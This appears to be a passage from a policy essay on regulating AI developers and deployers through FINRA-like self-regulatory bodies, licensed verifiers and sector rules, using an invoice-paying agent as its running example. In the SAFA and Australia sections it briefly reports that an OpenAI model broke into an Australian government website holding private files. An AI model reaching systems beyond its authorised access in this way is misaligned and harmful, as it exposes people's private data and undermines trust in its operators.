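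### What SAFA could do without a government above it

The companies tentatively call their body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in September that they hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. No reliable report of a launch had appeared by early December 2026.

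SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing pledges, and certify auditors. Its founders hadn't decided whether it should test models itself. SAFA would do considerably more than the companies' current group, the Frontier Model Forum, which identifies best practices, supports research and shares information.

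SAFA's founders took FINRA as their model, but SAFA would be an industry code rather than a supervised SRO, because no agency would approve its rules or write one that it refused to write. Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that reports of the plan don't set out its enforcement powers. The founders don't control how Meta or open-source developers reach the market, so they would have trouble excluding anyone who ignored the rules. Large customers or insurers could make SAFA's approval more valuable by asking for it.

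The choice of leaders also shows why nominations matter. According to 李, the companies' working group considered several well-known outsiders, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. One possible scientific adviser was Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. He might be very good at the job, but he probably wouldn't qualify for an independent seat under FINRA's definition.

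In the meantime, SAFA could still supply the common testing method that the White House Accord lacks. It could also require its members to report incidents faster. In June 2026, an OpenAI model broke into a section of an Australian government website that held private files, but OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, when it wrote to a generic inbox that staff checked once a day. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Australia now plans a government regulator and mandatory reports of AI security breaches. An Australian law could require reports too, but it could also punish a company that stayed silent.

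### Licensed private verifiers

Governments could instead license several private organizations to compete for the work of checking AI companies. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a version called "regulatory markets". The government would set the required results, such as a maximum rate of harmful mistakes. Companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator, which would choose its own methods for achieving them.

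Policy analyst Dean Ball has proposed a voluntary version for developers of the most advanced models. A developer that earned a certificate from an approved private body would gain protection from some lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, took a similar approach. The state attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications, and a certificate would help a developer defend itself in court.

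Competition could make verifiers cheaper and more inventive, but it could also make them lenient, because companies choose who checks them. Suppose a verifier can earn an extra $5 million a year by approving nearly everyone, and its license is worth $40 million. The threat of losing the license will deter the verifier only if the chance of losing it that year is more than one in eight. The government would therefore have to check the verifiers' work fairly often. An SRO avoids this particular problem because its members can't choose a more lenient SRO.

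Verifiers also need reliable tests. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is a bigger problem for testing models than for supervising an invoice agent, because an auditor can compare approvals with bank records whichever model the agent uses.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has borrowed part of this approach. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and evaluators inside AI companies. Government agencies or licensed third parties would run the tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Unlike Ball's plan, Amodei's would not protect companies from liability if they followed the rules.

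Protection from lawsuits gives companies a reason to join a voluntary system, but it leaves injured parties to bear the losses if the certificate turns out to be worthless. If an agent leaked a supplier's bank details, the supplier might be unable to recover its losses because the company responsible had passed an inspection. Where the law makes inspection compulsory, companies don't need this protection as an incentive.

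The table compares the main proposals, including whether each one covers the supervision of agents in use.

| Proposal | Who runs the body | Government's power | Supervision of agents in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | A board with an independent majority | Approves rules, and can write one if the body fails to | Partial: examiners check developers' monitoring after release |
| Google's FARO | An industry body like FINRA | Federal supervision | Not a stated focus: it mainly sets standards for models |
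| Hassabis's essay | A board that includes independent experts and open-source developers | Federal supervision, with help on security tests | No: it tests models before release |
| Reported Treasury plan | An independent body like FINRA | SEC oversight | No: it vets models |
| SAFA | Leaders whom the three companies choose | None | Not in the reported plan, though it covers incident reports |
| Hadfield and Clark | Competing private regulators | Licenses them and sets the results | Possible, if the government asks for it |
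| Ball | Competing private certifiers | Authorizes and oversees them | No: it certifies developers |
| SB 813, as introduced | Private certifiers | The state attorney general designates them | Possible, where an agent is part of a certified application |

None of these proposals specifically requires the manufacturer to have someone check its agent's payments. Hadfield and Clark's proposal is the easiest to extend to the manufacturer, because the government could require any company that uses agents to hire a verifier. Extending Thomas's would take more work, since its members, examiners and tests are all for developers.

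### Capture

Capture occurs when a regulator shifts its decisions toward the interests of the firms it regulates. Critics have long accused FINRA of this. Senator Elizabeth Warren has criticized it for putting brokerages ahead of investors. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has complained that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply.

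Kahn also cites a study by SLCG Economic Consulting. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but used it on none in the first year, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms on securities cases, so it isn't neutral, and another analyst might have counted fewer. Bennett's complaint is harder to dismiss because he used to run the department that sought the fines.

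Thomas replies to the charge of capture that good design can prevent it, especially an independent majority on the board and an agency that can step in. FINRA has both. These safeguards may have kept it from being more lenient, but they clearly haven't satisfied its critics. Thomas's newer ideas, such as charging for computing power, might work better, though no SRO for AI has tried them.

He also expects developers to want their rivals examined. This is plausible when a few companies compete for the same customers, though they could quietly agree to go easy on each other. The incentive would be weaker among companies that use agents, because a manufacturer has little reason to care whether a hospital supervises the agent that schedules its appointments.

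Critics also say that large companies will use the rules to keep out small ones. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that big AI companies could afford the fixed costs, but the many businesses with small custom models could not. In July, however, he had said that Hassabis's idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation of frontier AI. His view may depend on what the rules require and who writes them. Some people in the industry also worry that SAFA might make it harder for open-source developers to compete or help write the standards.

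Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. A compliance program that costs $500,000 a year takes 0.05 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $1 billion, but 25 percent if the company earns $2 million. Thomas replies that for developers of frontier models, the cost of taking part is tiny compared with the cost of computing. This is a good answer for those developers, but it doesn't help a small business that uses an agent. Such a business needs rules whose burden grows with what the agent does. For example, if it had to approve ten new bank accounts a month and each took five minutes, the rule would take 50 minutes of work a month.

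Exempting small companies altogether would leave other risks. Safety advocates point out that people can download and alter small models, which may then have few safeguards. A small company's agent can also send a large payment to the wrong account.

Companies that are ahead in the AI race have another reason to support limits, because a slower race might help them stay ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. This is a reason not to let Anthropic decide whom the proposed rules cover, though it doesn't make the rules bad. Thomas proposes that the supervising agency set the membership threshold, because existing members would want to set it to their own advantage.

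Amodei has written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes this line and welcomes independent audits, but doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. A new Congress may have to decide how much to rely on such audits. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which makes a law more likely than it was in 2026, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the White House may resist.

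Congress could also create a government regulator instead of an SRO, as Australia plans to. Thomas concedes that such an agency could in theory have the same advantages, including industry funding, faster procedures and salaries high enough to attract AI engineers. He prefers an SRO because Congress has never given a direct regulator all of these but has repeatedly given them to SROs. This is a reasonable argument about what Congress is likely to pass, but it is weaker for supervising invoice agents, because comparing approvals with bank records doesn't require an examiner paid $1 million.

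### Seats for companies that use agents

If an SRO did cover supervision, who held its industry seats would matter as much as how many there were. Developers would probably want the manufacturer to pay a clerk to approve risky payments. The manufacturer would rather have the developer build an agent that makes fewer mistakes and stops by itself when it is unsure. If developers held all 10 industry seats, they could push most of the work onto companies that had no vote.

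Giving five seats to developers and five to deployers would make this harder. It would also split the industry vote on many questions about which group should do what, so the independent governors would decide the outcome more often. Both groups might still agree to leave the costs with the supplier whose bank details the agent leaked. The independent governors should therefore include people who know how agents harm outsiders, as well as people who know how AI models work.

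## Staying within constitutional and antitrust limits

Even an SRO for AI agents with a well-balanced board could lose in court in the United States. The main legal risk for a body created by statute is the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits Congress's ability to give government power to private bodies without government control. For a body that companies set up on their own, such as SAFA, the main risk is antitrust law, which limits what competitors can agree on among themselves.

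### Who has the last word?

In 1935 Congress let part of the coal industry set working hours for the rest. If the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum hours with representatives of more than half the miners, other producers had to accept them. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), objecting that Congress had given power to private people whose interests might conflict with those of the competitors they regulated.

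Congress then tried a different design for coal prices, in which boards of producers proposed minimum prices that a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this design in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because, as the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) explains, the boards were subordinate to the commission, which made the final decision. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court likewise allowed a private company to calculate the figures behind a charge on telecom carriers because the Federal Communications Commission could revise them first.

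In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, FINRA wanted to expel Alpine, a broker-dealer, through an expedited process, and Alpine asked a court to stop it. The trial judge refused because the SEC can review all of FINRA's decisions, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *Court of Appeals Partially Rules in Favor of Alpine Securities* (2024). In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, partly disagreed. It barred FINRA from carrying out an expulsion until the SEC had reviewed it, as Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) reports. Otherwise Alpine could be out of the securities business before the SEC reviewed its case. The ruling was preliminary, and Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA’s Constitutionality* (2024) reports that the judges, who split 2–1, left Alpine's main constitutional challenges undecided.

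### The horseracing cases

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 lets a private body, the Authority, write and enforce rules on doping and racetrack safety, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At first the FTC could reject a rule only if it was inconsistent with the act. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's policy. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2022 that this limited review gave the Authority too much power. Congress responded by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, and no appeals court has struck down the amended rulemaking provisions.

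The courts still disagree about enforcement. In June 2026, the Fifth Circuit ruled in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that the Authority's enforcement powers were unconstitutional. The act lets the Authority investigate, search, issue subpoenas, impose fines and sue without the FTC's permission. The FTC can review a fine afterwards, but the judges thought this came too late. They compared the Authority to a group of car enthusiasts who stop speeding drivers and write tickets that the police later review. One veterinarian received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban after the Authority's investigators searched his trailer, where he had left two buckets of a newly banned substance. Penalties like these take effect at once unless a judge or the FTC suspends them.

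The Sixth Circuit had unanimously upheld the same law in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) quotes the court's view that the Authority "lacks the final say over rulemaking and enforcement". The FTC can write rules about how the Authority enforces the law, and it can reconsider any penalty from scratch. It has approved a rule that requires the Authority to get the FTC's permission before issuing a subpoena or bringing a suit. The Fifth Circuit answers that Congress gave those powers to the Authority and an agency can't take them away by rule.

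Both courts accept that a court can strike down a law on its face only if the law has no valid application, but they disagree about whether the enforcement provisions have one. The Department of Justice offers the example of a jockey who uses his riding crop too often. The Authority could penalize him after watching a video of the race, and the FTC could watch the same video and reverse the penalty. This argument is good for fines that the FTC can suspend but less convincing for searches, which the FTC can't undo.

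The Authority and the government asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. Their petitions were pending on August 28, and a final ruling before 2027 was unlikely.

### Which decisions need review first?

These cases suggest a working rule that the government has to step in earlier when a decision binds people who can't refuse it and later review can't repair the damage. The table applies this rule to an SRO for AI agents, and is stricter than the Sixth Circuit requires because a national body can't choose which appeals court will hear a challenge.

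| The SRO's decision | What the agency should do before it takes effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Publish advice or tests that nobody has to follow | Nothing | The SRO uses no government power |
| Adopt a binding rule | Approve it, and keep the power to change it | *Sunshine Anthracite* and the amended horseracing law |
| Issue a subpoena, search an office or sue | Give permission, under a power written into the statute | The Fifth Circuit's ruling |
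| Fine or suspend a company | Have time to review the penalty and put it on hold | A precaution, since the courts disagree about later review |
| Expel a company or ban its agents | Finish its review | *Alpine* |

The grid statute already has a version of the fourth row. A NERC penalty can't take effect until at least the 31st day after NERC files notice with FERC. An AI statute could also copy powers that the Fifth Circuit found in the SEC's relationship with FINRA but not in the horseracing law. The SEC can investigate brokers itself, take over enforcement, remove FINRA's governors for cause and withdraw its recognition of FINRA. The judges gave no opinion on whether FINRA itself is constitutional.

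All this review could make an SRO as slow as the agency whose work it was supposed to reduce. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, therefore recommends dividing the work. Several private bodies would develop tests and do routine audits, each under an agency that already knows the subject. An agency would decide whether to impose sanctions or block a model, or would promptly review a private body's decision before it took effect. The statute would set deadlines for that review. This could work well for agents that pay invoices, since most examinations would only compare approvals with bank records and few would end in a penalty. But a company whose agent also handles medical records might have to answer to two bodies.

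### The Appointments Clause and *Trump v. Slaughter*

Zac Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, raises an objection in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026) that more review wouldn't fix. He argues that because FINRA's staff examine firms and enforce federal law, it should be run by officers appointed under the Appointments Clause, which controls how the federal government chooses its officers, and it isn't. If he is right, an AI regulator copied from FINRA would be unconstitutional, as FINRA itself is.

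Courts have so far not accepted the argument that the Appointments Clause applies to the personnel of self-regulatory organizations. The trial judge in *Alpine* held that it doesn't apply to FINRA's personnel because FINRA is private. The Fifth Circuit reached the same conclusion about the directors of the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, even though it struck down the Authority's enforcement powers.

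Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, takes a less absolute position in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He sees a serious argument for giving private experts substantial authority, because the government lacks expertise and moves slowly. But he calls the argument incomplete, because self-regulation has repeatedly failed and faces constitutional barriers. Unlike Morgan's argument, his seems to leave room for a carefully designed body.

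According to Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*, Alpine argued that FINRA was either a private body with too much government power or a government body with improperly appointed officers. More government control weakens the first claim but can strengthen the second. Under *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.*, a 1995 Supreme Court decision, a corporation is part of the government if a special law created it for government purposes and the government permanently appoints most of its directors. The supervising agency should therefore control the SRO's decisions without appointing most of its board. Thomas's plan to let the agency veto candidates for independent seats probably avoids making the SRO part of the government, but a court could disagree.

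The law on removing the supervising agency's leaders has also changed. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress couldn't limit the president's power to remove FTC commissioners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that the reasoning extends to the heads of most independent agencies, though the Court dealt with the Federal Reserve separately.

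This may slightly help an SRO survive a nondelegation challenge, because the president controls the agency that controls the SRO. But Congress probably can't protect the agency's leaders from being fired for approving a rule the president dislikes. Congress can still require the agency to meet deadlines, give reasons and defend its decisions in court, whoever leads it.

### Why an agreement on supervision can break antitrust law

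The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. A company that loses money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times its loss.

Suppose the two sellers of invoice agents from the earlier example agree that each will spend $3 million a year on supervision. Customers may get safer agents, but they may also pay more, and they can no longer buy a cheaper agent with less supervision. A court would probably weigh these effects if the agreement only set a safety standard. If the sellers also agreed to charge a $500 monthly fee to cover the cost, they would be fixing prices.

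A court can strike down even a modest-looking industry rule under antitrust law without fully weighing its benefits. In *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters* (1982), Judge Greene did this to a ban on advertising two unrelated products in a short commercial, because the ban raised demand for the airtime that the stations were selling.

Safety isn't an automatic defense either. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court wouldn't let an industry justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself was harmful. If AI companies agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous, their defense would be fairly similar.

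In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct wire connections with two Texas brokerage firms that didn't belong to it, and refused to explain why or give the firms a hearing. The Court held that the exchange had broken antitrust law. Securities law protected the exchange's self-regulation from antitrust law only as far as necessary to make securities law work, and the SEC had no power to review the exchange's order. In 1975, the Court protected the exchange's fixed commissions, even though they were open price fixing, because the SEC had authority over them and actively reviewed them.

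### Four ways to lower the risk

The safest route is a statute that exempts particular conduct, such as following an agency-approved supervision rule, from antitrust law. Congress would have to pass it, and the exemption has to be narrow enough that companies can't use it to fix prices.

Government approval without a statute offers much less protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defense that officials had known about and tacitly approved their price-fixing scheme. The White House's request that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agree on standards would therefore not protect them by itself. The companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue, but a letter wouldn't stop a competitor from suing.

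Open standards procedures also make it harder for some companies to write a rule that shuts out others. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to vote at a fire-safety association's meeting, where they blocked approval of plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld an antitrust verdict against one of the steel conduit makers. A 2004 law gives some antitrust protection to standards bodies that have open, balanced procedures and a right of appeal. Courts must weigh the benefits of their standards, and a body that notifies the government of its work faces ordinary instead of triple damages. The law does not extend these protections to the companies that take part in the standards body.

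The last option is a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act. The government sponsors the agreement, and the attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive one wouldn't achieve its purpose. Companies then have an antitrust defense for actions within its terms. The federal government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The power might suit an agreement to stop agents from attacking power stations, but an agreement to stop them from forging invoices would be hard to justify as national defense.

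People disagree about whether AI companies need a law before they can regulate themselves jointly. Le360 (2026), a Moroccan news site, reported that even a body the industry set up itself would need one, partly to avoid accusations of collusion. David Sacks warned of an AI cartel and told each company to act alone, even if this meant slowing down unilaterally. SAFA's founders were planning to start without a law. Whether one is needed probably depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing test methods carries little antitrust risk, while a joint decision to delay new models would be hard to defend without an exemption.

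### Checking a sample rule

Consider a rule that a named employee must approve every payment an agent makes to a new bank account before the money moves.

Under a statute, the SRO proposes the rule, and the supervising agency takes public comments and approves it. The agency can also rewrite it later, so the rule should pass the nondelegation test in both the Fifth and Sixth Circuits. Suppose an examiner finds that the manufacturer's employees approved only 188 of 200 such payments. The examiner would need the agency's permission to subpoena the records. If the SRO imposed a $50,000 fine, the agency would have a month to put it on hold, but a ban on using payment agents could not take effect until the agency decided. The companies are exempt from antitrust law when they follow the rule, but not when they agree on what to charge for agents that comply with it.

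Without a statute, SAFA could publish the same rule. The nondelegation test would not apply, because SAFA would have no government power and companies could ignore the rule. The test could apply if a federal agency required its contractors to follow whatever version SAFA had most recently adopted, since SAFA could then change their legal duties by itself. The agency could avoid this problem by adopting one specific version and reviewing any changes.

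Whether the rule was legal under antitrust law would depend on how SAFA's members used it. If SAFA wrote it through an open process and each company decided for itself whether to follow it, the rule would probably be legal. If the members required customers to buy an approval service that only they sold, it would start to resemble the broadcasters' rule on commercials. If they agreed to cut off every customer that broke the rule, a court might see a group boycott, especially if customers got no explanation or hearing. A manufacturer that lost $200,000 this way and won its case could collect $600,000.

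Each model provider could instead put the rule in its own contracts without consulting the others. That is generally legal, though customers could still switch to a provider without the rule.

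## Choosing whom to bind

A law that requires a named employee to approve every payment to a new bank account must specify which companies it covers. Identifying those companies was easier for FINRA and NERC, because each oversees one industry whose firms are easy to identify and deals mainly with one kind of harm (cheated investors for FINRA, blackouts for NERC). But the same AI agent could work in a brokerage, a hospital and a shop. Its mistakes might cost an investor her savings or give a patient the wrong dose, and few examiners would know the warning signs of both.

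### Developers, deployers or existing regulators

An SRO could cover only AI developers, as most of the 2026 proposals would, or it could cover every company that deploys agents. Instead of creating an SRO, Congress could have each industry's existing regulator add rules on agents.

| | One body for developers | One body for all deployers | Existing sector regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the work | Knows models well, but not the businesses that use them | Knows agents in general, but no single trade well | Know their trade well, but often not AI |
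| Ability to inspect | Can test models, but can't watch a customer's staff | Can check staff and records, with enough examiners | Already examine firms in some industries |
| Number of members | Probably dozens at most | Tens of thousands or more | No new members |
| Gaps | Permissions, staffing and review | Limits built into the model | Industries without examiners, such as most of retail |
| Duplicated duties | Few | Many, for firms that already have a regulator | Many, for developers that sell to several industries |

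A body for developers would be the smallest but would still have trouble inspecting its members. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that outside testers now get access to models at each company's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. A statute could guarantee access, but even unlimited access to a model wouldn't show whether a clerk at a customer's company reads the payments she approves.

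A body for all deployers could find that out, but it would be huge. The United States has about six million businesses with employees. If one in a hundred used an agent that could spend money or change important records, the body would have 60,000 members, about 19 times as many as FINRA has. Examining each member once every four years would mean 15,000 examinations a year, which would take 750 examiners if each could do 20 a year.

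Existing regulators have an advantage because they know what normal work looks like. Greg Sadler, lead author of an Australian report based on the views of 64 experts, said nobody disputed that the medical regulator should handle AI in medical devices or that the aviation regulator should handle AI in aviation. He complained in EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) that no regulator was responsible for the broader risks of general-purpose models.

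Financial regulators have also started to publish guidance on agents, such as Ruppert's article for FINRA's members, but it is fairly general so far. A 2025 report by IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, covers agents too, but Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) conclude in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* that it identifies gaps in governance without proposing controls that a firm could implement. They also examined the regulatory filings of 100 of the largest US money managers. Of the 75 that disclosed using AI, only 24 disclosed a formal policy for governing it. Some of the others may have had a policy and not mentioned it, but the result suggests that an experienced regulator isn't enough unless it has written a specific rule.

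### What each side can supply

Sadler compared making businesses responsible for risks inside a developer's model to telling drivers to install their own airbags. This is a good argument for putting some duties on developers. But a developer can't check that a retailer's clerk is paying attention, just as a carmaker can't check that a driver is sober.

The EU's AI Act splits supervision along these lines for high-risk systems. *Article 14* requires a system's provider, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight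 to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think that even correct use endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and report the problem.

Applied to the invoice agent, a similar split might look like this:

| Element of supervision | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | Builds a pause that the agent can't skip | Decides which payments need approval and who gives it |
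| Stopping the agent | Builds a stop control that shows which payments went through | Gives someone the authority to use it |
| Permissions | Makes narrow permissions possible | Sets the payment cap and the list of suppliers |
| Competent reviewers | Explains the agent's known weaknesses | Trains the reviewers and gives them enough time |
| Review afterwards | Makes the agent record what it did | Keeps the records and checks a sample |
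| Repeated mistakes | Corrects the agent for every customer | Suspends the agent and reports the mistake |

Often a third company builds the agent on a model it licenses from the developer. The duty to build the pause should fall on whoever writes the software that sends the payment, because the model's developer may never see that software. If the retailer builds its own agent from an open-weight model, it will have to do most of the work in both columns.

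Article 14 partly lets the provider decide how to divide the work with the deployer, since the provider can either build a safeguard into the system or identify a measure for the deployer to carry out. A seller of high-risk systems could therefore avoid some engineering by telling customers to have a trained employee check everything. Article 26 lets the deployer organize its own staff for this work but still requires it to follow the instructions. For the invoice agent, the same instruction would bring back much of the work that the agent was supposed to save. An SRO could prevent this by listing the safeguards that sellers must build themselves.

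Most of these EU duties are also hard to measure. Article 14 sets a number only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognize faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

### The invoice agent in three businesses

Suppose a broker-dealer, an electric utility and a retailer in the United States all use the same invoice agent, and it pays a forged $40,000 invoice at each.

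Some rules apply to all three. Federal law requires publicly traded companies to have internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that they make payments only as management has authorized. In 2018 the SEC described nine listed companies that had lost nearly $100 million in total to fraudulent emails, some from people posing as suppliers, and warned companies to consider such fraud when they design their controls. The controls requirement is probably the closest existing rule to a minimum supervision rule for the invoice agent, but it doesn't require a person to approve any particular payment, and it doesn't cover most private companies.

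The broker-dealer must follow the most additional rules. It must keep accurate records of its expenses, and FINRA requires it to supervise its securities business, though paying a forged bill for office furniture is only marginally part of that business. It may also have to report the fraud to the government under anti-money-laundering law. Aldridge and Krawciw explain that a firm has 30 days to report after it detects the relevant facts, or 60 if it has no suspect, and can't tell the subject about the report. An agent that automatically emails suppliers to explain why their payments are on hold could therefore break the law. These duties apply whether a person or an agent made the payment.

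The utility must follow NERC's cybersecurity standards, but those cover computer systems whose failure or misuse could quickly affect the grid, which would not normally include an invoice agent on the office network. If the agent wrongly stopped paying the contractor who cuts the trees, and a tree then grew too close to a line, NERC could penalize the utility under its tree-clearing standard without examining the agent. The state commission that sets electricity prices could also refuse to let the utility charge its customers for a careless payment, so shareholders would bear the $40,000 loss.

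No regulator routinely examines the retailer's payments to suppliers. The card networks' security rules apply if the agent can reach customers' card numbers, and state laws require notice to people whose personal data it leaks. The FTC can act against unfair practices, usually after someone complains. Regulation E, a federal rule on electronic transfers, typically gives a bank ten business days to make a preliminary decision on a disputed payment, but it protects only consumers, so it wouldn't help the retailer recover its $40,000.

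None of these rules specifically requires a named employee to approve a payment to a new bank account. FINRA could easily add this requirement to its examinations because its examiners already visit the broker-dealer. NERC would find it harder because its statute is about grid reliability. The retailer would need either a new regulator or a rule that someone can enforce without regular visits.

### The EU's horizontal law

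The AI Act is the best-known "horizontal" AI law, meaning one that applies across industries. However, its human oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI in products that safety law already regulates, as well as stand-alone systems for certain uses, such as employment, education and access to essential services.

These duties probably wouldn't apply to the invoice agent at any of the three companies, even in Europe. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page treats AI used in electricity supply as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component, and an agent that pays bills is not one. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the Commission's draft guidelines as a "narrow gateway" to high-risk status. But if the retailer also used its agent to screen job applicants, the oversight duties would apply to that work.

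The duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. They now begin on December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. McCann FitzGerald adds that a stand-alone system already in use before December 2027 stays exempt until its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If replacing the underlying model doesn't count as a significant change, a company could keep an old exemption for what is in practice a new agent.

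### Australia's plan for frontier companies

On November 10, 2026, Australia announced a regulator for frontier AI companies after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
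- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- publish their safety and security frameworks;
- adapt as standards change.

The Australian government could impose "significant penalties", but it hasn't said how large they would be or which companies would count as frontier. It expects to bring legislation to parliament in early 2027, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). In December 2025 it still preferred voluntary guidance and targeted changes to existing laws.

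The government also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offense. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, this would apply to a company that develops a model and fails to take reasonable steps to stop it from doing harm. The offense could give developers a strong reason to build better stop controls, but it wouldn't apply to a retailer that gave its agent unlimited access to a bank account.

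Most Australian organizations would have no new duties under the November plan. A parliamentary committee went further in its final report and called for accountability when agents do work that people or companies would otherwise do. It also asked the government to consider how chatbots that give legal or financial advice fit with the rules for those professions. The committee's report changes no law, but *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, advises businesses to require approval for agents' consequential actions and to keep records of them.

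### A common floor with sector supplements

Congress could combine the three scopes. It could set a short list of rules for any company whose agent can take certain risky actions, such as moving money, deleting records or sending out confidential data. Each sector's regulator would examine its own firms and add rules where the work requires them. A separate body for developers could test the pause and the stop control once, on behalf of all the developers' customers.

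For example, the common floor could require a named employee to approve payments to new accounts. FINRA could also bar agents from telling anyone about a report to the money-laundering authorities, and a hospital regulator could require a clinician to approve any change to a dose. The retailer would have to follow only the floor. This would close the largest gap in the sectoral approach without requiring one body to understand every industry.

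The AI Act already does something similar for banks and other financial firms. Under Article 26, firms subject to EU rules on internal governance meet their duty to monitor a high-risk system by following those rules. They still have to assign competent people to oversee the system.

The main objection is that regulators will fight over who is in charge, as the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission did in the early 1980s when both claimed authority over futures tied to stocks. The compromise that Congress wrote into law banned futures on individual stocks until 2000. Agents could cause similar disputes because one agent can do several jobs. If a supermarket's agent orders drugs for its pharmacy and pays the supplier, a health regulator and the body that enforces the common floor might both want to examine it, or each might leave it to the other.

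The statute could prevent many of these disputes by making one regulator responsible for each company's examinations, with the common body covering companies that have no regulator. It could also count compliance with a stricter sector rule as compliance with the minimum requirements, so that the supermarket wouldn't need two approvals for one payment. Someone would still have to decide which rule is stricter, and a company facing a fine would have an incentive to argue that the wrong regulator had imposed it. These disputes would be a problem, but probably a smaller one than leaving the retailer's agent with no examiner.

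## Writing the minimum supervision rule from FINRA's example

A common minimum rule for supervising AI agents needs wording that a retailer can follow and an examiner can check. FINRA has spent years writing such rules for human brokers, and FINRA's *Supervision* groups three of them into one scheme. Rule 3110 requires a firm to set up a supervisory system, Rule 3120 requires it to test that system, and Rule 3130 requires its chief executive to sign an annual certificate about it.

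### Turning "supervise" into duties

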